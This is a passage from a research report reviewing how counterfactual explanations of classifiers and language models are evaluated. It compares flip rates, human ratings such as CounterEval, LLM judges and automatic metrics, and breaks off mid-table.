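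These results are from 2024, and newer models have narrowed the gap considerably. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), whenever a language model's edit left the label unchanged, the model received feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that had mattered most, and tried again. With three open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this method flipped between 96% and 100% of a BERT classifier's decisions on IMDB reviews, with perplexities between 32 and 53. Even a single prompt to the largest model, LLaMA 3.3, flipped 92%. The finding that prompted language models write well but often fail to flip the label no longer holds for film reviews.

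It still partly holds for harder tasks. On SNLI, the same approach flipped between 44% and 83% of labels. On news articles sorted by topic, LLaMA 3.3 flipped 42% of labels with a single prompt and 98% with all the feedback combined, but the edited articles' similarity to the originals fell from 0.71 to 0.46. The model is then arguably writing a different article, which shows much less about why the classifier gave the original its label.

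### The reason stays with the reader

An edited text doesn't include a reason for its label, so someone who sees edit B may conclude that the temperature of the food decided the label, or the conjunction, or both. CEval would give edit B the same scores whichever of these explanations accompanied it, because its formulas don't use explanatory sentences. It therefore can't show whether "It would have been positive had the food been hot" is a good explanation.

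Real reviews give the reader far more changes to sort out. Successful edits changed an average of 25 tokens when crowd workers made them, 38.5 with MICE and 73.9 with LLaMA-2. Some of these changes will have been needed to flip the label and others only keep the text coherent, but the reader can't tell which are which from the edited review. An evaluator could undo the changes one at a time and rerun the classifier after each. In edit B, restoring "but" gives edit A, which the classifier labels negative, so the change of conjunction was necessary. These results could be evidence for or against a stated reason, but CEval doesn't collect them.

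The iFlip study also tested whether its edits explained anything, by having three participants rate edits of ten news articles on, among other things, whether each one "sufficiently explains the model's decision". The participants could judge whether an edit made sense as a change of topic, but not which words the classifier had relied on.

### Models that edit their own input

In CEval, one program writes the edit and another makes the decision. A language model can do both, and it might seem to be in a better position to explain a decision that was its own. (Here it still explains itself with an edited input; self-explanations in free text need different tests.)

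Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on six datasets. Each model answered a question, rewrote it so that the model's answer would change to a given alternative, and then answered the rewritten version. In one example, a school maths problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total with gummy worms. LLaMA 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 pounds. When asked for a version with the answer 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3, but the correct change was to 3.5. The correct answer to the model's version is 22, and the model answered 26.

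The maths problems were by far the hardest. When the models answered the rewritten problem in a fresh conversation, they reached the target in at most 13% of cases. On short film reviews, the seven models' validity ranged from 42% to 99%. On hypothetical decisions about loans, medical treatment and the like, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Mistral Small had similar validity (90% and 84%), but LLaMA's successful edits changed about twice as much of the text.

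Results also depended heavily on whether the model could still see the earlier conversation when it answered the rewritten question. On the maths problems, Mistral Small reached the target in 0% of cases without the conversation and 86% with it. The conversation contains the target answer, so the model could repeat it. In other cases the conversation lowered validity. On film reviews, validity fell from 92% to 54% for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A test of self-explanation should use a fresh conversation, because its purpose is to show how the model would have decided if it had received the altered input originally.

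### Why the smallest change so often fails

The models that Mayne and colleagues tested could give valid counterfactuals or small ones, but rarely both. When asked for any counterfactual, the models found the nearest valid one in only 2.9% of cases. To make a house count as expensive, OpenAI's o3 answered with the largest house in the dataset (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, o3 gave valid answers for houses that overshot by only about 1% of the span of the dataset, but just 40% of its answers were valid.

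The loan example shows how this trade-off can arise. Suppose a model would approve the applicant at an income of £41,000 or more, but can only estimate that threshold to within a few thousand pounds. If the applicant asks what would change the decision, the model can answer £80,000, which is safe but gives the applicant little information. If the applicant asks for the smallest sufficient income, the model's answer has to be close to its estimate. It might answer £39,000, which would require a smaller raise, but the model would still reject the applicant at that income.

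A model that cannot locate its own threshold exactly must therefore choose between safe answers and precise ones. A program that can test inputs on the classifier has an easier task. MICE's search, for example, flipped the classifier's decision on every review in CEval while changing about half as many tokens as LLaMA-2.

The most likely explanation for the failures is that the models didn't predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model, which often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity on the house data only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to account for the failures, at least in the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four houses in 98% to 100% of trials. Unstable behaviour doesn't seem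 to account for them either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91% of LLaMA 3.3's failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

### Larger models and more targeted edits

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and a two-label version of SNLI. Averaged over three ways of prompting, LLaMA's flip rate on the reviews rose from 4% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest. Across all settings, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models did not achieve this by rewriting more of the text.

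Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but their own results for the basic prompt fit the newer study better. In 18 comparisons between models of the same family, the larger model did better in 12 and worse in five.

The disagreement with Mayne and colleagues probably has more to do with the tasks. A language model needs no special insight into itself to guess that replacing "dull" with "engaging" will make a review positive, since most people can guess that too. Guessing the exact age at which it starts to predict heart disease is much harder. The two studies also measure small changes differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how close the edit is to the original, and say they don't claim to have found the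 smallest possible edit. Their sample prompt turns "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", though one of those changes might have been enough.

They call the flip rate "faithfulness", but in this report's terms it measures validity. They also measured how many of a model's changes fell on passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. This share rose with model size too, from 33% to 50% for LLaMA on the reviews. It measures agreement with people, so a model that relied on cues people hadn't marked would score badly even if its edits changed exactly those cues.

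One prompting method had the model list the words behind its decision and then change only those. Its edits were usually the closest to the original text and overlapped most with human evidence, but compared with the basic prompt, it raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in nine. For the three largest Qwen models, it lowered the flip rate on both tasks, even though the edits looked more like good explanations to a human reader.

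All ten models in that study date from 2024. Current models may well do better, particularly if they can test an edit in a fresh conversation before presenting it.

### Which model should check the flip

All these flip rates depend on which model labels the edited text. Wang and colleagues' survey of text counterfactuals found that researchers have used human annotators, separately trained classifiers and votes among several models. They all report the result as validity, although the numbers don't necessarily measure the same thing.

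A counterfactual meant to explain a model's decision has to be checked with that model. A more accurate model would be a worse choice because it might not share the quirks that the explanation should reveal. But researchers who want edited texts as training data need to know whether the correct label has changed, regardless of what any particular model predicts.

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied this second use. They had five language models edit news articles, film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs with two prompting methods, then compared the labels from 15 judge models with those from 90 native English speakers. For each combination of model and prompting method, the speakers labelled a sample of 45 texts per dataset, with at least two people labelling each text. Agreement between the human labellers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55.

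The same judge could overestimate how many edits worked on one task and underestimate it on another. People found that 62% of the film reviews Qwen2.5-7B had edited with one of the methods had a new label, but the figure was 86% when Qwen was the judge. On SNLI, people found that every edit had worked, compared with 56% when Qwen was the judge. (The paper prints only the differences and describes them as judge minus people, but they must be people minus judge, since some judges' figures would otherwise exceed 100%.) Even the best judges were off by an average of 23 percentage points.

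The human labels may not be fully reliable either. On SNLI, the flip rate based on these labels was exactly 100% for all ten combinations of model and method, which is hard to believe when some of the models have only 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suspect that the annotators were reacting to conspicuous inserted words.

Judge models from a different family, with no extra training on the dataset, agreed with people most often. Judges trained on the dataset agreed with people less often, even though they were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. Edited texts can be strange in ways ordinary texts aren't. In one example, LLaMA 3 edited a baseball report to make it read as business news, writing that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters". The edited article still describes a win over the New York Mets, and a judge model's reasoning alternated between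 the conflicting signals.

If the classifier under study labelled this article "business", the edit would be a valid counterfactual, and it would show that a few financial terms can make the classifier mistake a report of a baseball game for business news. Adding the same article to a training set as an example of business news would teach the next classifier to make that mistake.

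## CounterEval: asking 206 people to rate explanations

CEval has no score for sentences that explain a decision. CounterEval, a similarly named dataset, consists of such sentences and people's ratings of them. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected the ratings for *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* because no widely used set of human-rated counterfactual explanations existed. They prepared 30 scenarios, and 206 people rated the explanation in each one on eight scales.

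In one scenario, respondents imagine being 31 years old with an increased risk of diabetes, a glucose level of 173 and an insulin level of 160. According to the explanation, they would need to lower their glucose to 130 and raise their insulin to 181 to avoid the increased risk.

The scenarios came from programs that search for counterfactuals in standard tables, such as census data on income and medical data on diabetes. The researchers changed some of the results to get both good and bad explanations. Some suggest a much larger pay rise than others, some require a lower level of education, and some change the person's age or gender. All the explanations are clearly worded so that clumsy phrasing would not affect the other ratings.

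| Scale | What respondents judged | Mean | Range of scenario averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | Whether it explains effectively how to reach a different outcome | 3.02 | 1.40 to 5.21 |
| Feasibility | Whether the suggested actions are practical and realistic | 3.27 | 1.34 to 5.11 |
| Consistency | Whether the parts fit together without contradiction | 3.69 | 1.77 to 5.43 |
| Completeness | Whether it is sufficient to explain the outcome | 3.38 | 1.78 to 5.33 |
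| Trust | Whether the changes would bring about the desired outcome | 3.16 | 1.42 to 5.32 |
| Understandability | Whether they understood the phrasing | 4.82 | 3.92 to 5.58 |
| Fairness | Whether it is unbiased and avoids sensitive features | 3.89 | 1.61 to 5.42 |
| Complexity | Whether it is too simple (−2) or too complex (2) | −0.26 | −1.03 to 0.84 |

All scales except complexity run from 1 to 6. The respondents, recruited online, took 42 minutes on average, which left only 84 seconds to read each scenario and give eight ratings. Together they spent about 144 hours, or nearly five hours per explanation. The researchers removed ten people who had failed several quality checks, for example by rating a change of birthplace as feasible. The remaining 196 people's ratings apply only to these 30 explanations, so anyone with a new explanation method would have to pay for new ratings.

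The trust scale comes closest to measuring validity, but it records people's opinions on something that researchers could test by running a classifier. The diabetes question doesn't mention a classifier and presents the risk as a fact about the person, so respondents were judging medical advice. Domnich and colleagues don't report checking whether the scenarios they altered would still change a classifier's decision.

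### Eight scales, one impression

Every pair of scales correlated significantly, except complexity and fairness. Domnich and colleagues think this is probably because people grade an explanation as a whole and rate each quality in light of the others. If so, respondents may rate an incomplete explanation as highly complete because they liked it for another reason, such as advice that was easy to follow.

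The questionnaire may have encouraged this. The scenarios appeared in random order, but the scales always came in the same order, and the published sample question starts with overall satisfaction. Respondents therefore rated their overall satisfaction before they had considered the seven qualities meant to explain it.

Some of the overlap may still be real. An explanation that tells people to become younger is both infeasible and unfair, so an ideal judge would rate it low on both scales. Researchers could find out how much is real by changing one quality at a time. For example, if adding a missing step to an explanation also raised its fairness rating, the likely reason would be general approval. Until someone does this, the data don't establish that CounterEval's scales measure eight separate qualities.

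A follow-up by Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, examined the overlap more closely using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for many correlated ratings. A single factor accounted for 40.5% of the variance in the seven specific scales. Feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust and fairness had loadings on it between 0.63 and 0.79, where a loading of 1 would mean that the scale and the factor were the same thing. Understandability had a loading of 0.37 and complexity only 0.03.

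The researchers also used a linear regression to predict each person's satisfaction from their other seven ratings, then repeated the regression without feasibility and trust. The table shows how much predicted satisfaction changes when one rating rises by one point and the others stay the same.

| Rating | All seven ratings | Without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 | |
| Feasibility | 0.36 | |
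| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Understandability | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Variance explained | 76% | 58% |

Domnich and colleagues conclude that feasibility and trust matter most to users. These two are the best predictors of satisfaction, but the weights are a poor guide to what people care about because the scales carry much of the same information. When feasibility and trust are left out (second column), the weight of consistency rises almost fivefold and that of fairness more than tenfold. A designer who read only the first column might decide that fairness hardly matters, although every scenario with a low fairness rating also had low satisfaction.

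The regression also predicts opinions from other opinions that the same person gave within a minute or so. It is no surprise that this works better than predicting them from computed properties of the counterfactual, which correlate only weakly with people's ratings according to Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*

### Models that imitate the raters

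Collecting ratings took 144 hours of participants' time, which is impractical to repeat for every new method, so the original study also trained language models to predict the ratings. For each scenario and scale, the researchers averaged the 196 ratings and labelled the average "low", "medium" or "high". This gave 240 items, a fifth of which they kept for testing. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 got 63% right without training on the ratings, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, reached 85% after training.

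In that test, the models had already seen the scenarios in training, together with ratings on other scales. This helps considerably because the scales overlap so much. A model that has learned that people found a scenario infeasible can guess that they were also dissatisfied with it. When the researchers tested the models on six new scenarios, the larger one got 81% right and the smaller one 74%. For feasibility, the larger model's accuracy was 67% on new scenarios, compared with 96% in the easier test. For trust, it was 50%, no better than before training. These figures are rough because each depends on only six scenarios. The model's perfect score for understandability was also easier to get, since no scenario had a low average and the model only had to tell "medium" from "high".

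More training data would probably improve these numbers, but the model would still not learn anything about faithfulness. Suppose that respondent $i$ gives explanation $j$ the rating

$$r_{ij} = q(t_j) + e_{ij},$$

where $t_j$ is the text of the scenario, $q(t_j)$ is what a typical respondent would give it, and $e_{ij}$ is this respondent's personal deviation. If the deviations are independent, averaging over 196 people makes them 14 times smaller, and the result is close to $q(t_j)$. This is what the language model learns to predict. The classifier $f$ does not occur in $q$, because the respondents never saw how it behaved. With more respondents or a better language model, the estimate of $q$ becomes more precise, but it contains no more information about $f$.

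The diabetes scenario shows how this could do harm. The questionnaire gives the normal range for insulin as 16 to 166, so a careful reader will object to the advice to raise it to 181. But if the classifier does treat a high insulin level as a sign of low risk, the explanation describes the classifier correctly and exposes a fault in it. A model that imitates careful readers would give this explanation a low mark, and a developer who used the model to choose between explanations would pick one that hid the fault. Domnich and colleagues warn that developers could end up "gaming" such a grader by producing explanations that it scores highly.

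In the later iFlip study, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate edited texts from 1 to 6 for completeness, satisfaction and feasibility, using CounterEval's scales and definitions. They told the model whether each edit had changed the classifier's label, which CounterEval's respondents never learned. But it is unclear what the feasibility scale measures here, since nobody has to carry out the changes to a news article.

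### Why reading an explanation is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg gave the general reason for keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness in 2020. Their argument is short, and it helps to spell out the steps:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, one has to compare it with how the model reached its output.
2. People don't know how the model reached its output. "If they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary."
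3. They can therefore only compare the explanation with what seems reasonable to them, which is a judgement of plausibility.
4. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct explanations in advance for others to use as a reference.

Jacovi and Goldberg extend the argument to tests of whether explanations help people with a task. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with these explanations than without them, because they reject any answer whose explanation looks silly. The explanations are useful but completely unfaithful, since the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

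*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still makes this distinction, treating plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as separate dimensions that each need their own evaluation.

The second step is somewhat too strong. People can partly understand a model, and a researcher can test an explanation method on a model simple enough to understand completely. The step does hold in most user studies, where people see an input, an output and an explanation of a model they know nothing about.

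Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested something close to it. They showed 80 people the reasoning that two language models had written while solving simple maths problems. For each of 50 questions, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if deleted. The researchers knew the answers because they had deleted the sentences and rerun the models. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time, so agreement was a poor sign of correctness.

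One question shows why the task was so hard. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one of the four options mentioned that each sprint was 60 m, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting that sentence may only have delayed the remark about the 60 metres, so someone who chose the wrong option could still have understood how the model solved the problem. The result is good evidence that people can't identify causal links by reading a text, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the solution as a whole.

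### What people can judge

Jacovi and Goldberg call usefulness important in its own right, so they would largely agree that faithfulness isn't all that matters and that people are good judges of whether an explanation is clear, feasible and useful. But these three qualities depend on readers in different ways.

Readers are the best judges of clarity, because an explanation that confuses most of the people it is meant for is unclear. Ratings of feasibility depend more on who is asked. A person with diabetes knows better than an online volunteer how hard it is to lower their glucose level, and only 25 of CounterEval's 206 respondents had any medical background. The follow-up reports that people with medical or machine-learning experience rated the explanations differently (p = 0.016 and 0.030). That is plausible, but the researchers tested six characteristics, and neither result would pass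 the usual correction for six tests, which requires a p-value below 0.008.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also argue that ratings depend on expertise. Technical terms in an explanation of a diagnosis may impress a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. They want researchers to pay more attention to whether self-explanations help people make decisions and act on them, but they add that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". People's ratings may not show whether advice is useful, because that often depends on the model. The loan applicant from Wachter and colleagues' example might find it feasible to raise their income to £45,000 and be very satisfied with this advice, but it would be useless if the bank's software then refused the loan again.

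People can check faithfulness if they have the right evidence. In the diabetes scenario, an evaluator could make each change on its own and rerun the classifier, as with the edited restaurant review. If changing glucose alone removed the increased risk, a reader could see that the explanation asks for more than is needed. If the classifier required both changes, the odd advice about insulin would describe it correctly. Newer work, such as *Would this change your answer?* (2026), produces this kind of evidence for language models. That paper checks claims about a model's behaviour against how often the behaviour occurs before and after a change to the prompt.

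This reply is right. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies only when people judge faithfulness from the explanation alone, so people can still be asked to compare an explanation with experimental results. The experiment then provides most of the evidence about faithfulness, and the person is needed mainly to decide what the explanation claims.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite three studies to show that people often don't become suspicious when an explanation defends something false, which makes relying on their ratings more of a problem. In all three, the researchers told a language model which answer to defend. The texts were therefore not self-explanations in the strict sense, and the studies measure how persuasive they were rather than how faithful.

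In the earliest paper, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024), people rated how convincing the second-best answer to a common-sense question was, before and after reading an explanation in its favour. Three people rated the answer to each of 500 questions as 1, 3 or 5. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

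The study supports the claim that explanations can make wrong answers more convincing, but it does not support a ranking of the models. GPT-4 looks by far the most persuasive, but the average ratings of the three groups of answers already differed by up to 0.78 before raters read any explanations, when they should have been about equal. That difference is larger than the increase from any explanation. The answers that GPT-4 defended also had the lowest average rating afterwards. Explanations swayed two of the three language models that served as judges as well, so replacing the human raters would not have removed the problem.

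In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings for about $1,000. People rated the plausibility of answers to everyday questions from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o supplied arguments for the answer, against it or both. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45 on the two sets of questions, but lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. The researchers suggest that people become doubtful when someone argues for the obvious. Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, lowering their ratings by 1.39 and 1.08.

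The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of these differences could be due to different raters. But the drop of more than a full point is too large to dismiss, and the questions required only common sense, on which the raters needed no help. CounterEval's respondents had much less to go on when they judged whether a change would alter an outcome. (Palta and colleagues paid their raters $15 an hour. At that rate, CounterEval's ratings would have cost about $2,160, or $72 per explanation.)

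The largest of the three studies is Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), *When AI Persuades*. Its 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and an explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on, naming the explanation in about 65% of cases. In these cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. When participants relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

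The way the researchers divided the cases partly explains why the trust scores were nearly identical. Participants who knew enough to spot a wrong answer would probably have said they based their rating on their own knowledge, so the wrong answers left in the other group were mostly ones that participants hadn't spotted. The researchers had also removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy. Still, participants based most of their ratings on the explanation, and these ratings were almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

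People do notice some faults in explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. But participants relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with links to sources. A contradiction is visible in the text, so readers can find it without knowing anything about the model. This suggests that CounterEval's consistency scale asks people to rate something they can detect, even if their general impression also affects the rating.

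*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the study most directly relevant to faithfulness. Participants judged answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to difficult exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, and half of the answers were wrong. They were split into five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers. Participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58.0% when they saw an explanation defending the answer, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against it. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

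A much larger difference appeared when participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People who saw R1's own reasoning called it helpful in 56.5% of their responses, compared with 83% for explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards to defend the answer. R1's reasoning is long and hard to follow, and it may not be entirely faithful either. But a benchmark based on these ratings would have scored DeepSeek V3 higher, even though it had no part in producing the answers.

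## Automatic scores compared with human ratings

Researchers can compute scores for as many explanations as they like at almost no cost. If these scores also predicted how people would judge an explanation, most user studies would be unnecessary. In 2026, Liedeker and colleagues tested whether metrics for counterfactual explanations match users' perceptions.

The researchers trained classifiers on three tabular datasets on mushrooms (edible or poisonous), heart disease and obesity (seven levels). A search program generated counterfactuals, and they selected 85 that changed the classifier's decision. Participants saw each one as a table comparing the original case with the altered one, with the changes highlighted and a short written description.

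The 167 participants each rated 12 explanations, which gave 2,004 sets of ratings, or about 24 per explanation. They answered five questions: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. As with CounterEval, the answers largely reflected one general impression. A single component accounted for 74% of their variance, so the researchers averaged all five answers into an overall quality score. That score includes the accuracy question, which is about the prediction rather than the explanation.

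Each participant received £2.75 for about 15 minutes' work. That comes to roughly £460 in total, or £5.40 per explanation.

### Seven metrics for a changed case

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features change |
| Proximity | How large the changes are in total |
| Closeness | How far the altered case is from the most similar real cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other |
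| Oracle score | Whether a second classifier also gives the altered case the new label |
| Trust score | Whether the altered case looks more like its new class than like any other |
| Completeness | How much of the importance that SHAP gives to the top five features belongs to features that change |

The metrics' names can mislead, because a lower sparsity value means that fewer features change and a lower proximity value means that the altered case is nearer to the original. The trust score measures how close the altered case is to similar cases in its predicted class relative to those in the other class, not how much users trust the explanation. For example, if the classifier labels an altered mushroom edible, and the mushroom's average distance is 2 to the three most similar edible mushrooms and 6 to the three most similar poisonous ones, the trust score is 6/2 = 3. A score below 1 would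 mean that the mushroom is closer to the poisonous ones.

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

Some correlations were larger in individual datasets than those six figures suggest. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity each correlated negatively with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. In the obesity dataset, most correlations were positive, and those for diversity, trust score and completeness reached 0.37 to 0.52. In the heart disease dataset, no correlations were significant. Combining the datasets cancelled out some of these relationships. Some of the individual results could also be flukes, because seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets make 126 correlations,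 of which about six would be significant by chance.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But the direction of these results is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower numbers meant better ratings. The published averages seem to use the same scale, since otherwise understandability, which has the lowest average (1.87), would be the explanations' worst quality. The researchers don't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms and gave worse ratings to explanations with high trust scores.

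In an earlier experiment by the same group, *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues showed 280 people explanations of credit decisions with one, two or three features. About 35% of participants found explanations with one feature sufficiently detailed, compared with 50% for two and 60% for three. This does not settle the matter, because the mushroom result contradicts it if high ratings were favourable, and the obesity result fits it poorly if they were unfavourable.

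The metrics predict ratings poorly whichever way the scale runs. Liedeker and colleagues also tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of prediction model. They measured success by R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value is worse than that. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the example the paper presents in detail, the best combination reached 0.33 and the average was 0.07.

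The sample was very small for these tests. With 25 heart-disease explanations, each model learned from 20 and predicted the other five. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more within a dataset, but it could easily have missed one of 0.3. The results are good evidence that no metric or combination of metrics closely tracks ratings across all three datasets, but they don't rule out weaker relationships that would still be useful.

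### Edited sentences from the Federal Reserve

The Bielefeld group's metrics are for tables. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, made a similar comparison for edited texts in a specialist field. Their data were sentences from the committee that sets US interest rates. A classifier labels each one "hawkish" (favouring tighter monetary policy), "dovish" (favouring looser policy) or neutral. Three programs edited the sentences to change the label:

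- Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences. It receives no information about the classifier.
- PPLM keeps the start of a sentence and writes a new continuation, which a classifier steers towards the target label.
- RELITC masks influential words, as MICE does, and fills the gaps one at a time.

Each program produced five edits per sentence, and the researchers kept the one the classifier scored highest for the target label, or a random one if none had reached that label. Native English speakers then rated the fluency of 300 edits from 1 to 5, with five ratings per edit. Nine employees of three central banks also rated the fluency and plausibility of a small subset, and their averages in the table come from 15 edits of five original sentences.

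| | Polyjuice | PPLM | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target label | 34% | 51% | 74% |
| Edit distance | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Perplexity | 91.0 | 37.0 | 100.9 |
| Fluency, general public | 3.40 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, experts | 3.45 | 2.26 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, experts | 2.45 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

Perplexity was a very poor measure of fluency. PPLM had the best perplexity by a wide margin, but both groups of people ranked it last. Across the 300 edits, perplexity correlated at only −0.06 with the public's ratings. One reason is that PPLM stops after a fixed number of words, often in the middle of a sentence. Readers notice the missing ending, but perplexity depends only on how predictable the existing words are.

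Edit distance correlated more strongly with human ratings, at −0.21 for the public's fluency ratings and −0.56 for the experts'. People preferred smaller edits, but this seems to reflect differences between the programs, since PPLM makes the largest edits and leaves sentences unfinished. Among edits by the same program, the public's fluency ratings had no significant correlation with edit distance. In CEval, by contrast, LLaMA-2 made the largest edits and had the best text quality. Dobiczek and colleagues think the results differ because fewer changes pass as natural in a specialist subject. Another possible reason is that GPT-3.5 graded the texts in CEval.

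No metric correlated significantly with the experts' plausibility ratings, though with so few texts only a strong correlation would have been detectable. The experts rated plausibility by whether the edited sentence was realistic, fit the subject and conveyed the target sentiment. One original sentence said that the expansion in economic activity was "still robust". RELITC's edit, which was meant to be dovish, said that "the impact of the response is still robust", and an expert complained that this was too vague to carry a clear message. The criticism is fair, but an edit that sounds wrong to an expert may still describe the classifier correctly, as with the insulin advice in CounterEval.

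The general public's fluency ratings were close to the experts', which suggests that researchers can use cheaper raters to judge fluency. Raters earned £9 an hour and took about a minute for each page of three edits, so the 1,500 ratings cost roughly £75, or 25 pence per edit. The Bielefeld study spent £5.40 per explanation but collected far more answers for each one, so a single answer cost about five pence in both studies.

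### Scores that become targets

Human ratings had already diverged from automatic scores in an earlier study of question answering. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) examined systems from the public leaderboard for HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Each system answers a question and explains its answer by selecting the sentences that support it. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures how well the answer and selected sentences match a human-made reference.

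Seventy-five crowd workers assessed ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between automatic scores and their ratings were below 0.5. One artificial system gave the reference answers and sentences, so its joint-F1 was perfect, but seven of the ten real systems had higher usability ratings. With only five workers per system, the exact ranking is unreliable, but this system should have come close to the top if matching the reference were what made an explanation useful.

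The correlation between joint-F1 and the ratings also fell over time, from moderately positive among earlier systems to weak or even negative among later ones. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers of later systems may have found ways to raise joint-F1 that didn't help users. But the decline is weak evidence, because the analysis divided ten real systems among overlapping 12-month periods. The correlation could also have fallen because later systems all had similar joint-F1 scores, which would leave little variation to correlate with the ratings.

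The proposed remedy is to report several scores without averaging them. A system would then share first place unless another system was at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This makes it harder to win by improving one score at the expense of the rest, but many systems may tie. With six human ratings, eight of the 15 systems shared first place.

Scores from LLM judges, a newer kind of automatic score, can also match human ratings poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three LLM judges' scores for counterfactual explanations had weak or negative correlations with human ratings. Two of the judges, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, also did not agree with each other.

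### Bad metrics and different questions

A metric may correlate weakly with human ratings because it measures its target poorly, or because the metric and the ratings both work well but measure different things. Which explanation is more likely depends on what the metric is meant to measure. Perplexity is meant to measure fluency, which depends on how a text reads to people, so its failure to match their ratings is strong evidence against it. The flip rate measures how often a counterfactual changes the classifier's decision. Readers can't see those decisions, so a mismatch with their ratings is no reason to distrust the flip rate.

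To illustrate this, suppose again that the bank's software approves any loan applicant with an income of at least £41,000. The table gives four explanations for a rejected applicant, with invented clarity ratings.

| Explanation | Changes the decision | Clarity (1–5) |
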